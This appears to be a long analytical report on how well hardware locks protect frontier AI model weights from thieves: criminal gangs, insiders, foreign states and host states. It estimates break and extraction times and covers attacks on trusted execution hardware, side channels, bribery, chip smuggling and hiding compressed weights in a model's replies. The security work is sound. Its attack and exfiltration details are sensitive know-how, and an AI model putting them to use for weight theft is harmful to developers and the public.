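A model's estimated useful life also depends on how its capability is measured. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by practising tasks and receiving feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI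 models with roughly equal pretraining scores but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own figures put them 18 points apart, which is about 15 months of progress at 14 points a year.

If Kaplan is right, a limit on pretraining alone would leave h far from its value in a freeze, because new models would keep overtaking stolen ones through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could worsen its measured score at almost no cost without weakening the model. The limit might therefore slow progress less than it appeared to.

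But a thief could use reinforcement learning too. Under a limit on pretraining, the stolen weights would remain about as good a starting point as anyone was allowed to build, and a thief with enough chips and training tasks could keep improving them. Getting enough of both is a serious obstacle for a criminal group, since Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, but a much smaller one for a state with its own AI industry. The value half-life under such a limit could therefore be short for a criminal group and long for such a state.

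Stolen weights could suddenly lose value when a limit ends. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies might spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. If they then released the accumulated improvements together, weights that had kept their value for two years might lose most of it in a few weeks. Steady halving describes that pattern poorly, and a thief who expected the drop would hurry to use the weights before the limit rose.

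### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that the attacker gets close enough to the chips or the key service to steal every model. If each attempt has only a 50% chance of success, the expected share halves. The formula also leaves out unencrypted copies and bribed administrators, either of which can give a thief the weights in less time than A.

A repair can end a class break before the chip retires. If the vendor discovered and fixed the flaw in month 42 of the example, a year after the attacker first used it, the thief's share would fall from 47% to about 25%. But some flaws are in the silicon and can't be fixed, and the vendor won't repair a break that hasn't been noticed.

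If a developer runs one model on several generations or brands of hardware, the comparison should use the shortest A among them.

The example treats all 15 models as equally valuable when new. If each were worth 10% more than the one before, the thief's share would rise from 47% to about 60%, because the most valuable models arrive after the lock is broken.

The starting date, m, should be the month when the weights first reach a chip the attacker can break. Because there is a wait between training and release, using the public release date instead makes the theft look later in the model's life than it could be.

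**Thresholds.** For some uses, stolen weights lose all their value to the thief at once, when a free model crosses the same threshold. Suppose this happens after five months, and the weights keep their full value until then. If E is one month, the thief captures eight of the 15 models at full value, or 53%. If E is six months, the thief gets nothing. For such uses, a modest increase in extraction time can determine whether the thief gets anything of value.

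An average over 15 models is a reasonable guide to commercial losses, but a poor guide to the risk that someone will use a stolen model to help make a biological weapon, because one sufficiently capable model is enough. The relevant measure for that risk is the chance that the thief gets any such model before defences or free equivalents make the theft irrelevant, so a lock that protects 14 models out of 15 could still fail.

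## Could criminals, insiders or a foreign state obtain usable weights in time?

Break time and extraction time both depend on the attacker. A developer's employee may be able to copy readable weights without touching an accelerator, while a criminal gang with a million dollars may never get access to a chip that can obtain the key.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), provides the usual scale for comparing attackers. The scale classifies operations by their resources, so one intelligence agency can mount operations of several classes.

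| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
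| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a few at OC5. The budgets cover the operation but not what the attacker already owns. This matters most for states, which routinely reuse the tools they develop.

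RAND puts insiders and criminal gangs in the same category, OC3, because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have much less money and expertise than gangs, but they start with access that gangs lack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused all five of RAND's category definitions unchanged in 2026.

### How likely each class is to succeed

The 2024 report lists 38 ways to reach a model's weights and scores each from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. Each score corresponds to a range for the probability that a single operation succeeds. The table gives the ranges for the methods most relevant to a hardware lock.

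| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating hardware security | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Side channels, such as radio emissions | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Direct physical access to systems | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Finding less secure copies | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
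| Bribery and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

An ordinary state operation is at least twice as likely to find a poorly guarded copy of the weights as to break through the hardware lock, so most of the risk comes from copies the lock doesn't protect.

The percentages depend on several assumptions. The target is an average technology company with only basic security, but when the experts scored an attack on a specific defence, they assumed the company had that defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Each score is for the most capable member of an attacker class, so an OC3 figure may refer to a gang in one row and an employee in another.

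Multiplying the hardware figure by the figure for physical access would count the guards twice, because the hardware figure already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out the necessary earlier steps.

Repeated attempts raise the odds of success, but by less when they target the same chip. Five independent operations with a 30% chance each would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Operations against the same chip are not independent, because all five will fail if the chip has no flaw that the attacker can find.

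RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security and fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the published scores are rough midpoints of their opinions, not calculated averages. The experts agreed more about criminals than about states, and side channels were among the subjects they disagreed about most. The scores are therefore least reliable for state attacks on hardware.

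### How the scores have aged

RAND did not include penetrating hardware among the seven methods it marked as ones whose feasibility could change very rapidly. Within eighteen months, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing under $1,000 could extract a key from a current server. The 20% ceiling for criminals now looks too low for a server they own, but still reasonable for one in a guarded building.

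The side-channel row covers extracting either a full set of weights or a key. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the full set impractical to extract this way because the weights are so large, but they consider a key more feasible. A hardware lock depends on a key, so the higher end of each range is the better guide here.

AI may also have made the lower classes of attacker harder to tell apart. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly powerful. The size of that effect was uncertain enough in 2025 for the UK AI Security Institute to commission a randomised trial with 157 participants, which RAND describes in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

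Other scores are probably too high for a careful developer, because they are based on a company with basic security. A developer that tracks every copy of its weights and screens its staff should score lower on stray copies and bribery. It has less control over the hardware scores, which depend mainly on how the manufacturer built the chip.

### Criminals

A gang at the top of OC3 has $1 million and several months, which is barely enough money or time to attack a chip. At the laboratory rates Li quotes, mapping a chip much simpler than a current accelerator would cost about $0.3 million to $1.3 million. The gang could instead buy a software flaw unknown to the vendor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the platform. A flaw that opened NVIDIA's protected mode would probably cost near the top of that range, if anyone sold one.

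Access to the right chips limits a criminal gang more than money does. A gang can rent a protected GPU by the hour but cannot physically open the machine. It can buy a server and open it, but a key service would send a key to that server only if the service were lax enough to accept any genuine machine. The gang's main task would then be to steal the ciphertext from the developer's storage.

Waiting also makes more financial sense than attacking the hardware. Suppose the gang spends its full $1 million on the attack and has a 20% chance of success, the most that RAND's score allows. Each success would then cost $5 million on average. If the attack takes four months from the model's release and the weights lose half their value every three months, about 40% of the value is left. The gang would break even only if the new weights were worth about $12.6 million to it. If bribery cost the same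 and took as long but had a 70% chance of success, the break-even value would fall to $3.6 million. A gang determined to steal a model would therefore do better to bribe an insider than to attack the chip.

If the gang waits, it can usually get an equally capable open model for free within four to seven months. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models this choice by comparing what a capability is worth to someone with what it costs to acquire. The cost tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated the capability, as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. Controls that raise the cost delay acquisition for a limited time, and they work best on people for whom acquiring the capability is only just worthwhile. A profit-seeking gang fits that description well. It also has several potential suppliers. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American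 Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights.

Some groups cannot wait for open models to catch up. A gang that wants to blackmail the developer by threatening to publish the weights must act while the model still earns money. RAND also puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, and they might have to wait eight months or longer for an open model to match a closed model's biology skills. These groups face the same obstacles as other criminals but may accept worse odds.

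Hackers who steal money for a state belong in a higher class of attacker than ordinary criminal gangs. Nevo and colleagues cite an allegation that North Korea devotes 10–20% of its military budget to cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. Such a group could pay for hardware work that an ordinary gang could not afford.

### Technicians and employees

A hardware lock makes theft much harder for a data-centre technician, who can no longer simply copy the weights from the host machine's memory and has to attack a machine that the key service trusts.

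Some published attacks on server memory also require control of the operating system, which a technician who replaces faulty parts may not have. A technician working alone would have to learn the technique and test it on another server, which could take months.

A technician is more dangerous as an accomplice than alone, because a foreign intelligence service can develop the attack at home and pay the technician to attach the equipment. D is then the state's break time, and the technician's help shortens E. RAND's high scores for bribery suggest that finding such a person is often easier than defeating the chip.

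Stealing equipment would be less useful because an unplugged accelerator holds no weights. It does keep its identity, which a thief might use to request a key if the developer had not yet removed the chip from the approved list. Equipment theft does happen, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a US Navy civilian contractor whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with removing and reselling computers and hard drives.

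The lock adds no time for some of the developer's employees. A researcher who works with readable weights can copy them without attacking any hardware, and an administrator who controls the key service can approve a machine they choose. D is zero for both. E is the time to copy the file and get it out, perhaps hours for the researcher and days for the administrator. Monitoring or requiring a second person's approval might stop them, but those measures would work equally well without a hardware lock.

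According to RAND, a leading model has leaked irreversibly at least once and perhaps twice. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, and the company blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A hardware lock might have prevented the Mistral leak, since a customer can run a model without reading its weights. It would have been much less useful to Meta, which had shared LLaMA so that researchers could study and modify it.

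Inside a developer, the lock likewise protects weights from people who only need to keep the model running, but not from people whose work requires reading or changing them. RAND's experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Participants in a May 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues called human intelligence, which includes bribery and deception, the highest-priority threat to algorithmic secrets.

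### Getting the file out

An intruder who has reached readable weights through a network still has to send them out unnoticed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long this would take if the thief hid the weights in the replies that a model sends to its users. They assume that the thief already has unencrypted weights and faces no hardware protection. The time required is:

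days = (model size × compression ratio) / (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share usable for hidden data)

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or 28.8 trillion bits. The thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. Compression makes the file 32 times smaller. Their assumptions give the following times.

| What the service sends to an average user | Full size | Compressed 32-fold |
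|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's main finding, that compression cuts the time needed to steal the weights from months to days, applies to a service that sends text and images. Compression matters much less for a service that also sends video, because an attacker can send out the uncompressed weights in an afternoon.

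Compressing the file shortens the theft, which gives the defender less time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, the thief has an 89% chance of getting the full-size file out of the text-and-images service, and a chance of over 99% with compression. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, those chances would be 31% and 96%.

The thief can compress the file so heavily because further training can repair some of the damage. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression. At 0.58 bits, close to the 32-fold compression in the table, it scored 48.4%. A larger model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, though it received only a twentieth as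 much repair training.

These results support roughly 14-fold compression with little loss, at least for a small model. The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker, because it comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, without fully testing the model. Many services already store their weights at 8 or 4 bits each. A thief who reduces 4-bit weights to 1.15 bits makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller.

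A thief cannot compress ciphertext in this way, because compression depends on patterns in the data and sound encryption leaves none that the thief can use. The thief also cannot decide which details to discard without reading the weights. In the text-and-images example, stealing the encrypted model would therefore take 118 days instead of 3.7. If the thief already had the key, this would add almost four months to E, most of the useful life of a model stolen at release.

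But the developer gains that time only if every copy of the ciphertext is behind a slow connection. Copying a terabyte out of ordinary cloud storage at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. A developer who guards the encrypted file loosely, because it is useless without a key, loses most of the delay. An intruder with the key and a machine inside the network could also decrypt the weights there and compress them before sending them out, although the defender might notice the extra computing.

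### A foreign state

A foreign state can buy accelerators and study them in its own laboratory, where the developer cannot observe the work, which takes D. It must then use the break on machines in someone else's building, which is a large part of E. RAND's scores are for a state acting secretly from abroad, and a host state would have an easier task.

RAND did not design its scores to measure speed, but they allow a rough estimate of D for an OC4 operation. If a team has a 20–40% chance of penetrating the hardware in a year, and its chance of success stays constant from month to month, it would need 16 to 37 months to reach an even chance. The same calculation gives an implausible result for OC5. A 40–60% chance over two years implies an even chance after about two years, which is no faster than the middle of the OC4 range, even though an OC5 operation has ten times as many people and a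 hundred times the money.

Past attacks are a better guide to OC5. Working alone, Tarnovsky took about six months to break a security chip, and academics broke the newest server processors 12 to 22 months after they went on sale. An accelerator is more complicated, but a top-priority operation could assign hundreds of specialists to it as soon as the first chips went on sale. A plausible range for such an operation is six to eighteen months.

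A state may also have started work on an attack long before the developer adopted the lock. Current NVIDIA systems often depend on Intel or AMD processors, which governments have had reason to study for years. Nevo and colleagues warn that estimates of an attack's total cost can mislead, because states have already paid for much of the work. D could therefore be close to zero for the processor half of the lock.

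States can keep such discoveries secret for a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer's discovery of an unknown software flaw and its public disclosure by someone else. That is longer than the sixty months a chip stayed in service in the earlier example. The study covered software in general, so it is only a rough guide to accelerator firmware, but a model developer cannot count on the vendor finding and repairing a class break in time.

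After the break, E depends on whether the attack works remotely. If an intruder can exploit a firmware flaw over the network, the theft might take days or weeks. A physical attack needs a technician or a planted employee at the right site. Planting someone is slow and expensive, but the same person can help steal later models, so E could fall sharply after the first theft.

A foreign state may not need any of this. RAND gives both state classes more than an 80% chance of finding a less secure copy at an average technology company. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the F-35 fighter as its first example of state theft, and Nevo and colleagues list severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. These cases are good evidence that determined states get into well-funded organisations, but they are weak evidence about D because the intruders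 did not have to defeat a lock of this kind.

### The two-year standard

RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, as a system that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations, but does not specify for how long. A commenter on the December 2024 forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* suggested that once AI makes AI research ten times faster, developers would need an 80–90% chance of keeping its weights from a top-priority Chinese effort for two years. The commenter thought even stronger protection might be needed soon afterwards.

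Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measures short of "just not creating the target" could provide even 80% protection for two years. The two disagreed partly because the second commenter had taken "top priority" to mean as important to China as the survival of the state, whereas the first meant one of the year's three most important cyberattacks. After this clarification, the second commenter still did not think it reasonable to expect to protect a file in use for two years.

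The critic argued that RAND's measures overlook many standard spying techniques but did not name them, so that argument is hard to assess. The critic argued more convincingly that companies would refuse to adopt the necessary isolation and supply-chain controls, then install something weaker and treat it as equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to develop a workable SL5 standard, and also notes that this level of security is hard to combine with productivity.

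The 2024 RAND report supports the critic's view of present systems. It judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. But the first commenter was describing a goal, and the critic's experience does not show that it will remain out of reach.

Two years is longer than most individual models need a hardware lock's protection, but shorter than a chip's service life. The table converts the standard into the chance of a theft over other periods, assuming a constant monthly risk. The 50% row is an invented example of a system that fails the standard badly.

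| Chance of holding for two years | Theft within 7 months | Theft within 14 months | Theft within 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| 80% | 6% | 12% | 43% |
| 50% | 18% | 33% | 82% |

Even the system in the last row would have an 82% chance of protecting a newly released model for seven months, if no one had already broken in. A system that met the standard would still have a 23–43% chance of failing during five years of service. The critic could therefore be right about two years, and the lock could still be useful for the first models on a new chip.

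### Estimated break and extraction times

The estimates below are judgments based on RAND's scores and past attacks. D starts when a new accelerator goes on sale, and E includes obtaining the ciphertext if the attacker needs it. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the key service releases keys only to listed machines.

| Attacker | D | E | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur or lone professional (OC1–OC2) | Probably longer than the chip's service life | Not applicable without a break | High |
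| Criminal gang (OC3) | Probably more than three years | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Criminal gang, if the key service accepts any genuine machine | 0–3 months, to repeat a published attack | 1–4 months, mostly to steal the ciphertext | Medium |
| Data-centre technician working alone | 3–12 months where a published attack applies, otherwise probably years | Days to weeks | Low |
| Employee who can read the weights | None | Hours to days | High |
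| Employee who controls the key service | None | Days to weeks | High |
| Foreign state, standard operation (OC4) | 1–3 years | 2–6 months | Low |
| Foreign state, top-priority operation (OC5) | 6–18 months | 2 weeks to 3 months | Low |

The two rows for criminal gangs differ because of the key service's policy, which the developer can change without waiting for a new chip. Under the looser policy, a gang that has already learned the published attack could obtain a model one to four months after release, while the model is still better than any free one. Under the stricter policy, the gang would probably do better to wait for a free model to catch up.

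A model released with a new accelerator is reasonably safe from an OC4 operation that has to go through the lock, because even the shortest times in the table add up to 14 months, twice the upper end of the open-weight lag. An OC5 operation would need about six and a half months at its fastest, so it might just obtain the weights while they still had some value.

Later models on the same chip are much less safe. In the earlier example of 15 models over sixty months, an OC4 operation that succeeded with a D of 24 months and an E of three would capture about 40% of the models' total value. A successful OC5 operation with a D of 12 months and an E of one would capture 72%. An employee who can read every new model could take nearly all of it, however secure the chip is.

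## What if the host state controls the building and has its own chip industry?

The host state, the country where the data centre stands, can send people to a running machine whenever it likes, whereas a foreign state that has broken a chip's lock still has to get into a building that somebody else guards. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign nation would steal the weights in secret. It cautions that companies face "a significantly harder time securing their weights" in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations at home, but does not say how much harder. There appears to be no published estimate of D or E for a host state, so any range has to be based on past attacks and on what a host can buy, build and order people to do.

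An American developer that rents space in another country has only part of this problem, because its researchers and master copies stay at home and the host can reach only the models the developer sends abroad.

### What control of the building adds

Confidential computing is supposed to mean that a model's owner doesn't have to trust the company hosting the service, which is the goal stated in Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs. Current hardware falls short of that goal when that company can open the machines.

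TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server processors, requires the attacker to open the server and control its operating system. Criminals and technicians can rarely do both on a machine that a key service trusts, but a host state can do both on every machine in the building. Restricting keys to listed chips at known sites does not exclude the host, which controls those chips. If a model's key passes through a processor with a published flaw of this kind, D may be only the weeks or months it takes to reproduce the attack.

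Whoever runs the machines can also attack them through software. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists CacheWarp (2023), the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's protected virtual machines, and Heckler (2024), which worked against Intel's. In February 2025 Google found a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which let an attacker load malicious updates. Vendors can patch such flaws, and a key service can refuse machines whose attestation shows old firmware, so these attacks tend to stop working once someone reports them. The timeline also includes HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing encrypted data, though nobody has shown it working on a frontier model.

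A host state can leave an instrument attached to a server for months, whereas a bribed technician may get only one night. The extra time helps with methods that need long recordings, such as the BarraCUDA attack. But even unlimited time would not make these methods practical for a whole frontier model, so the host would still do better to target the decryption key.

States might also compel local employees and data-centre operators to cooperate with their intelligence services, as elsiejang1 points out. RAND's list of attack methods includes extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. These are risky for a foreign attacker, but a host can send the police and forbid employees to warn the developer. Background checks offer little protection here. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the most capable states without government help,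 and in a host's territory the developer would need that help from the government it is guarding against.

Specially designed data centers have the same weakness. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites designed to protect trained models from the most advanced states, with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. But a host government can overrule whoever enforces those restrictions, leaving the company little recourse. *AI Security Priorities* notes that private labs cannot conduct foreign relations and expects any durable international arrangement to need talks between governments.

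Finally, the host can copy the encrypted model from local storage and carry it out on a drive, because the developer has already delivered the ciphertext. In the earlier example, a thief who hid the same file in a chatbot's replies needed 118 days to get it out. Network monitoring slows a remote thief, but it would not detect the host's copy, which does not leave over the network.

### A host with imported chips

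The United Arab Emirates is the best-documented example of a host state that has large data centres but no advanced chip manufacturing. In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The Emirati AI company G42 leads a consortium with American partners to build this kind of infrastructure, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

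*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US export rule published in the Federal Register, sets the current terms. Since 10 July 2026, Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have been able to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The rule gives the same access to eight American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to their subsidiaries. G42 and Core42, another Emirati company, have this access until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.

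The rule determines who may receive chips but sets no standard for protecting the weights of models that run on them. Anthropic is not among the eight companies, but it uses cloud computing from three of them, and the approval covers the hardware whichever developer's model runs on it. The rule also lets approved Emirati buyers import some equipment useful for semiconductor packaging, the step that mounts and connects finished pieces of silicon. Packaging would give local engineers some relevant skills, but designing or making an accelerator requires much more.

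*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships differ significantly in how much operational control the American side keeps. This difference mainly affects E. If American staff run the building, the host has to open a server without their noticing, whereas if a state-backed company runs it, the people most likely to notice answer to the host.

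Control of the building can also change hands, so a developer that trusts its current host should still consider who might hold the building after a war. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the war with Iran made the Emirates rethink how and where to build critical infrastructure.

A Gulf state lacks people who have spent their careers designing accelerators or taking them apart. It could hire some and rent laboratories, but that would take time. It could also get a finished method from a state that has its own chip industry and wants a share of the results. D would then equal the partner's D, and the partner would gain access to machines it could not otherwise reach. American export controls try to stop chips from going from the Gulf to China, but they do much less to stop a technique from going from China to the Gulf.

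### A host that makes its own chips

China designs and manufactures its own accelerators, but they are well behind NVIDIA's. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that NVIDIA's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's latest, the Ascend 950PR, still lags NVIDIA's H100 from 2022. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States.

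People usually cite those figures to show how far behind China is in training models, but breaking a lock requires much less. A company that builds accelerators employs people who know how such a chip starts up, where it stores its secrets and how it exchanges data with its memory. Some of that expertise is specifically about locks. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's accelerators that, unlike NVIDIA's Blackwell, protects data without relying on a trusted CPU.

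Little public information exists about Chinese laboratories that reverse-engineer chips. We can safely infer that they exist, because a factory making advanced processors has to open failed ones and find the faulty circuit, and an attacker would use the same microscopes and probes. This kind of work can also be quick. In September 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and, about a week after it went on sale, identified the 7-nanometre process that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had used to make the phone's processor. Recognising a manufacturing process is far easier than extracting a key, so the example is evidence that access to the tools is routine, but it is little help in estimating D.

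China could also run the model it took. One percent of the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 620 B300s, and one copy of a very large model fits on one or two eight-GPU servers. Engineers would have to adapt the model to Huawei's software, which Chinese developers already do with their own models. Running thousands of copies as research assistants would be harder, because the chips would have to be diverted from other users.

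For American weights this case is still mostly hypothetical, because the leading American developers do not offer their models in mainland China. It would arise if an international agreement placed locked models in both countries, or if China took over a data centre elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese company's weights if an agreement required a lock on them and the Chinese government later wanted to bypass it.

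The United States has even more power over the chips on its own territory, because NVIDIA, AMD and Google are American companies. If the government could make a vendor sign altered firmware, or vouch for a machine that does not exist, it would not need to break the chips' security. American law might not permit such an order, but a foreign developer using American chips in an American building has no technical protection against one.

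### Practising on chips bought elsewhere

A host state can look for a way to break the lock by testing other machines of the same design as the developer's. It can start before the developer has signed a lease, and it can ruin as many chips as it likes without anyone outside noticing.

China has bought some of these chips legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, began reviewing sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case in January 2026 under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A seller's shipments to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American users, an American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance, and the buyer must screen remote users. These conditions cover supply and who uses the computing power, and are not designed to stop a buyer from taking a chip apart.

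NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months.

The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, and a break on it might not work on a Blackwell chip. A Chinese laboratory could get newer chips from smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. US prosecutors allege that Blackwell B200s were being diverted from April 2025, and by that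 summer the B200 was widely available on the Chinese grey market. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so a laboratory could order them from a dealer.

C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, used government procurement records to identify at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips that Chinese universities and research institutes acquired between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Nothing in the records suggests that they wanted the chips to study locks, but the purchases show that a state laboratory could easily get some. The chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, buying 500 chips to destroy would cost $15 million, a small part of the budget of up to $1 billion that RAND allows for a top-priority state operation. Those 500 chips would also be less than 0.2% of the lowest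 estimate of the number smugglers had already delivered.

The United States has tightened its rules since then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that from 19 November exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. Malaysia is an obvious target because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from it in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Stricter licensing could greatly reduce large-scale smuggling, but it would have to be almost perfect to deny a laboratory a few hundred chips. If the host were the United Arab Emirates, it would not need to smuggle chips, because its armed forces can now buy them without a licence.

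Suppose a laboratory gets its first chips three months after a new generation goes on sale and needs another twelve months to break them, so the method is ready in month 15. If the host's data centre starts running models on those chips in month 18, D has already passed when the first model arrives, and only the extraction time, E, still delays the host. With the four-month value half-life used earlier, the host gets 84% of each model's value if E is one month and about 96% if it is one week.

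D still protects models released on new hardware. If the developer put the new chips in the host's building on the first day, released a model every four months and stopped using the chips there after a year, the host would capture only about 15% of the value of the three models. If the developer kept using the chips there for five years, the host would capture 68% of the value of all 15 models.

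The practised method may not work unchanged on the developer's machines. They may run newer firmware, and each chip has its own secret, so the host has to repeat part of the work on them. If the vendor repairs the flaw before the model arrives, the host has to look for another. A flaw in the silicon would survive any update, so it is much more valuable to a patient host than one in software.

### Secret extraction and open seizure

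A host that wants the developer to keep sending models must steal them secretly. It has to make an opened server look like one under repair, avoid any foreign staff and cameras, and keep the machine's attestation looking normal. These steps lengthen E, especially the first time, but once the routine works, the host can repeat it with every new model. In the five-year example, if the break is ready from the start and E is one month, the host captures value equal to that of 12.6 new models.

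In an open seizure, soldiers or police take the building and cut its network connection so that the developer cannot shut the machines down remotely. The host no longer needs to hide what it is doing, but it must act quickly, because the developer will refuse all further key requests once it realises what has happened. The host is left with the machines already running, each of which loses its keys if it resets or loses power. Some might also erase themselves if the developer has configured them to.

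This rules out some methods that would work in secret. A stolen attestation key lets the host impersonate an approved machine, but only while the key service is still responding to requests. A host that relied on forged attestations would have to get the data key before seizing the building. Otherwise, by the time of the seizure, it would need a working attack that could extract the keys or weights from a running machine. Without either, it could use the model for as long as the servers stayed up, but could not copy it.

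Seizure also happens only once. A host that extracted the newest model within a week would get about 96% of its value, plus any older models in the building, but no later ones. Giving up a dozen later models for one makes little sense unless the developer was about to leave anyway, a war had ended the relationship, or the one model was worth more than all its successors. Thiergart and colleagues had the last case in mind when they wrote their draft security standard, which is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal research than for sale.

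Under a worldwide freeze on AI development, the host would have less reason to keep a theft secret, because there would be few later models to steal. One theft could give it nearly everything it could ever take. However, an open seizure would probably also end the agreement behind the freeze. Other developers would then resume work, and the stolen weights would start becoming obsolete again. Secrecy would therefore still have an advantage, because a secret theft would leave the agreement in place and keep the weights valuable.

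A host could also try something in between, such as a court order to hand over a few servers as evidence in a tax case, or a fire inspection that requires everyone to leave for the night. The developer would have to decide whether a suspicion of theft justified withdrawing its models at great cost.

### Are the newest chips too hard to open?

Nobody has published a key extraction that probed the inside of a chip as advanced as the H100. The circuits are extremely small, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, and opening the package may destroy both. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks encrypt every internal connection, which leaves less to tap from outside the chip. TEE.fail also worked on encrypted traffic, but it relied on deterministic encryption, which a well-designed link avoids.

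This is a strong objection to the idea that a Gulf state could break new hardware by itself. It is a weaker objection to the idea that China could, because China has engineers who work on similar circuits and can sacrifice hundreds of chips while learning.

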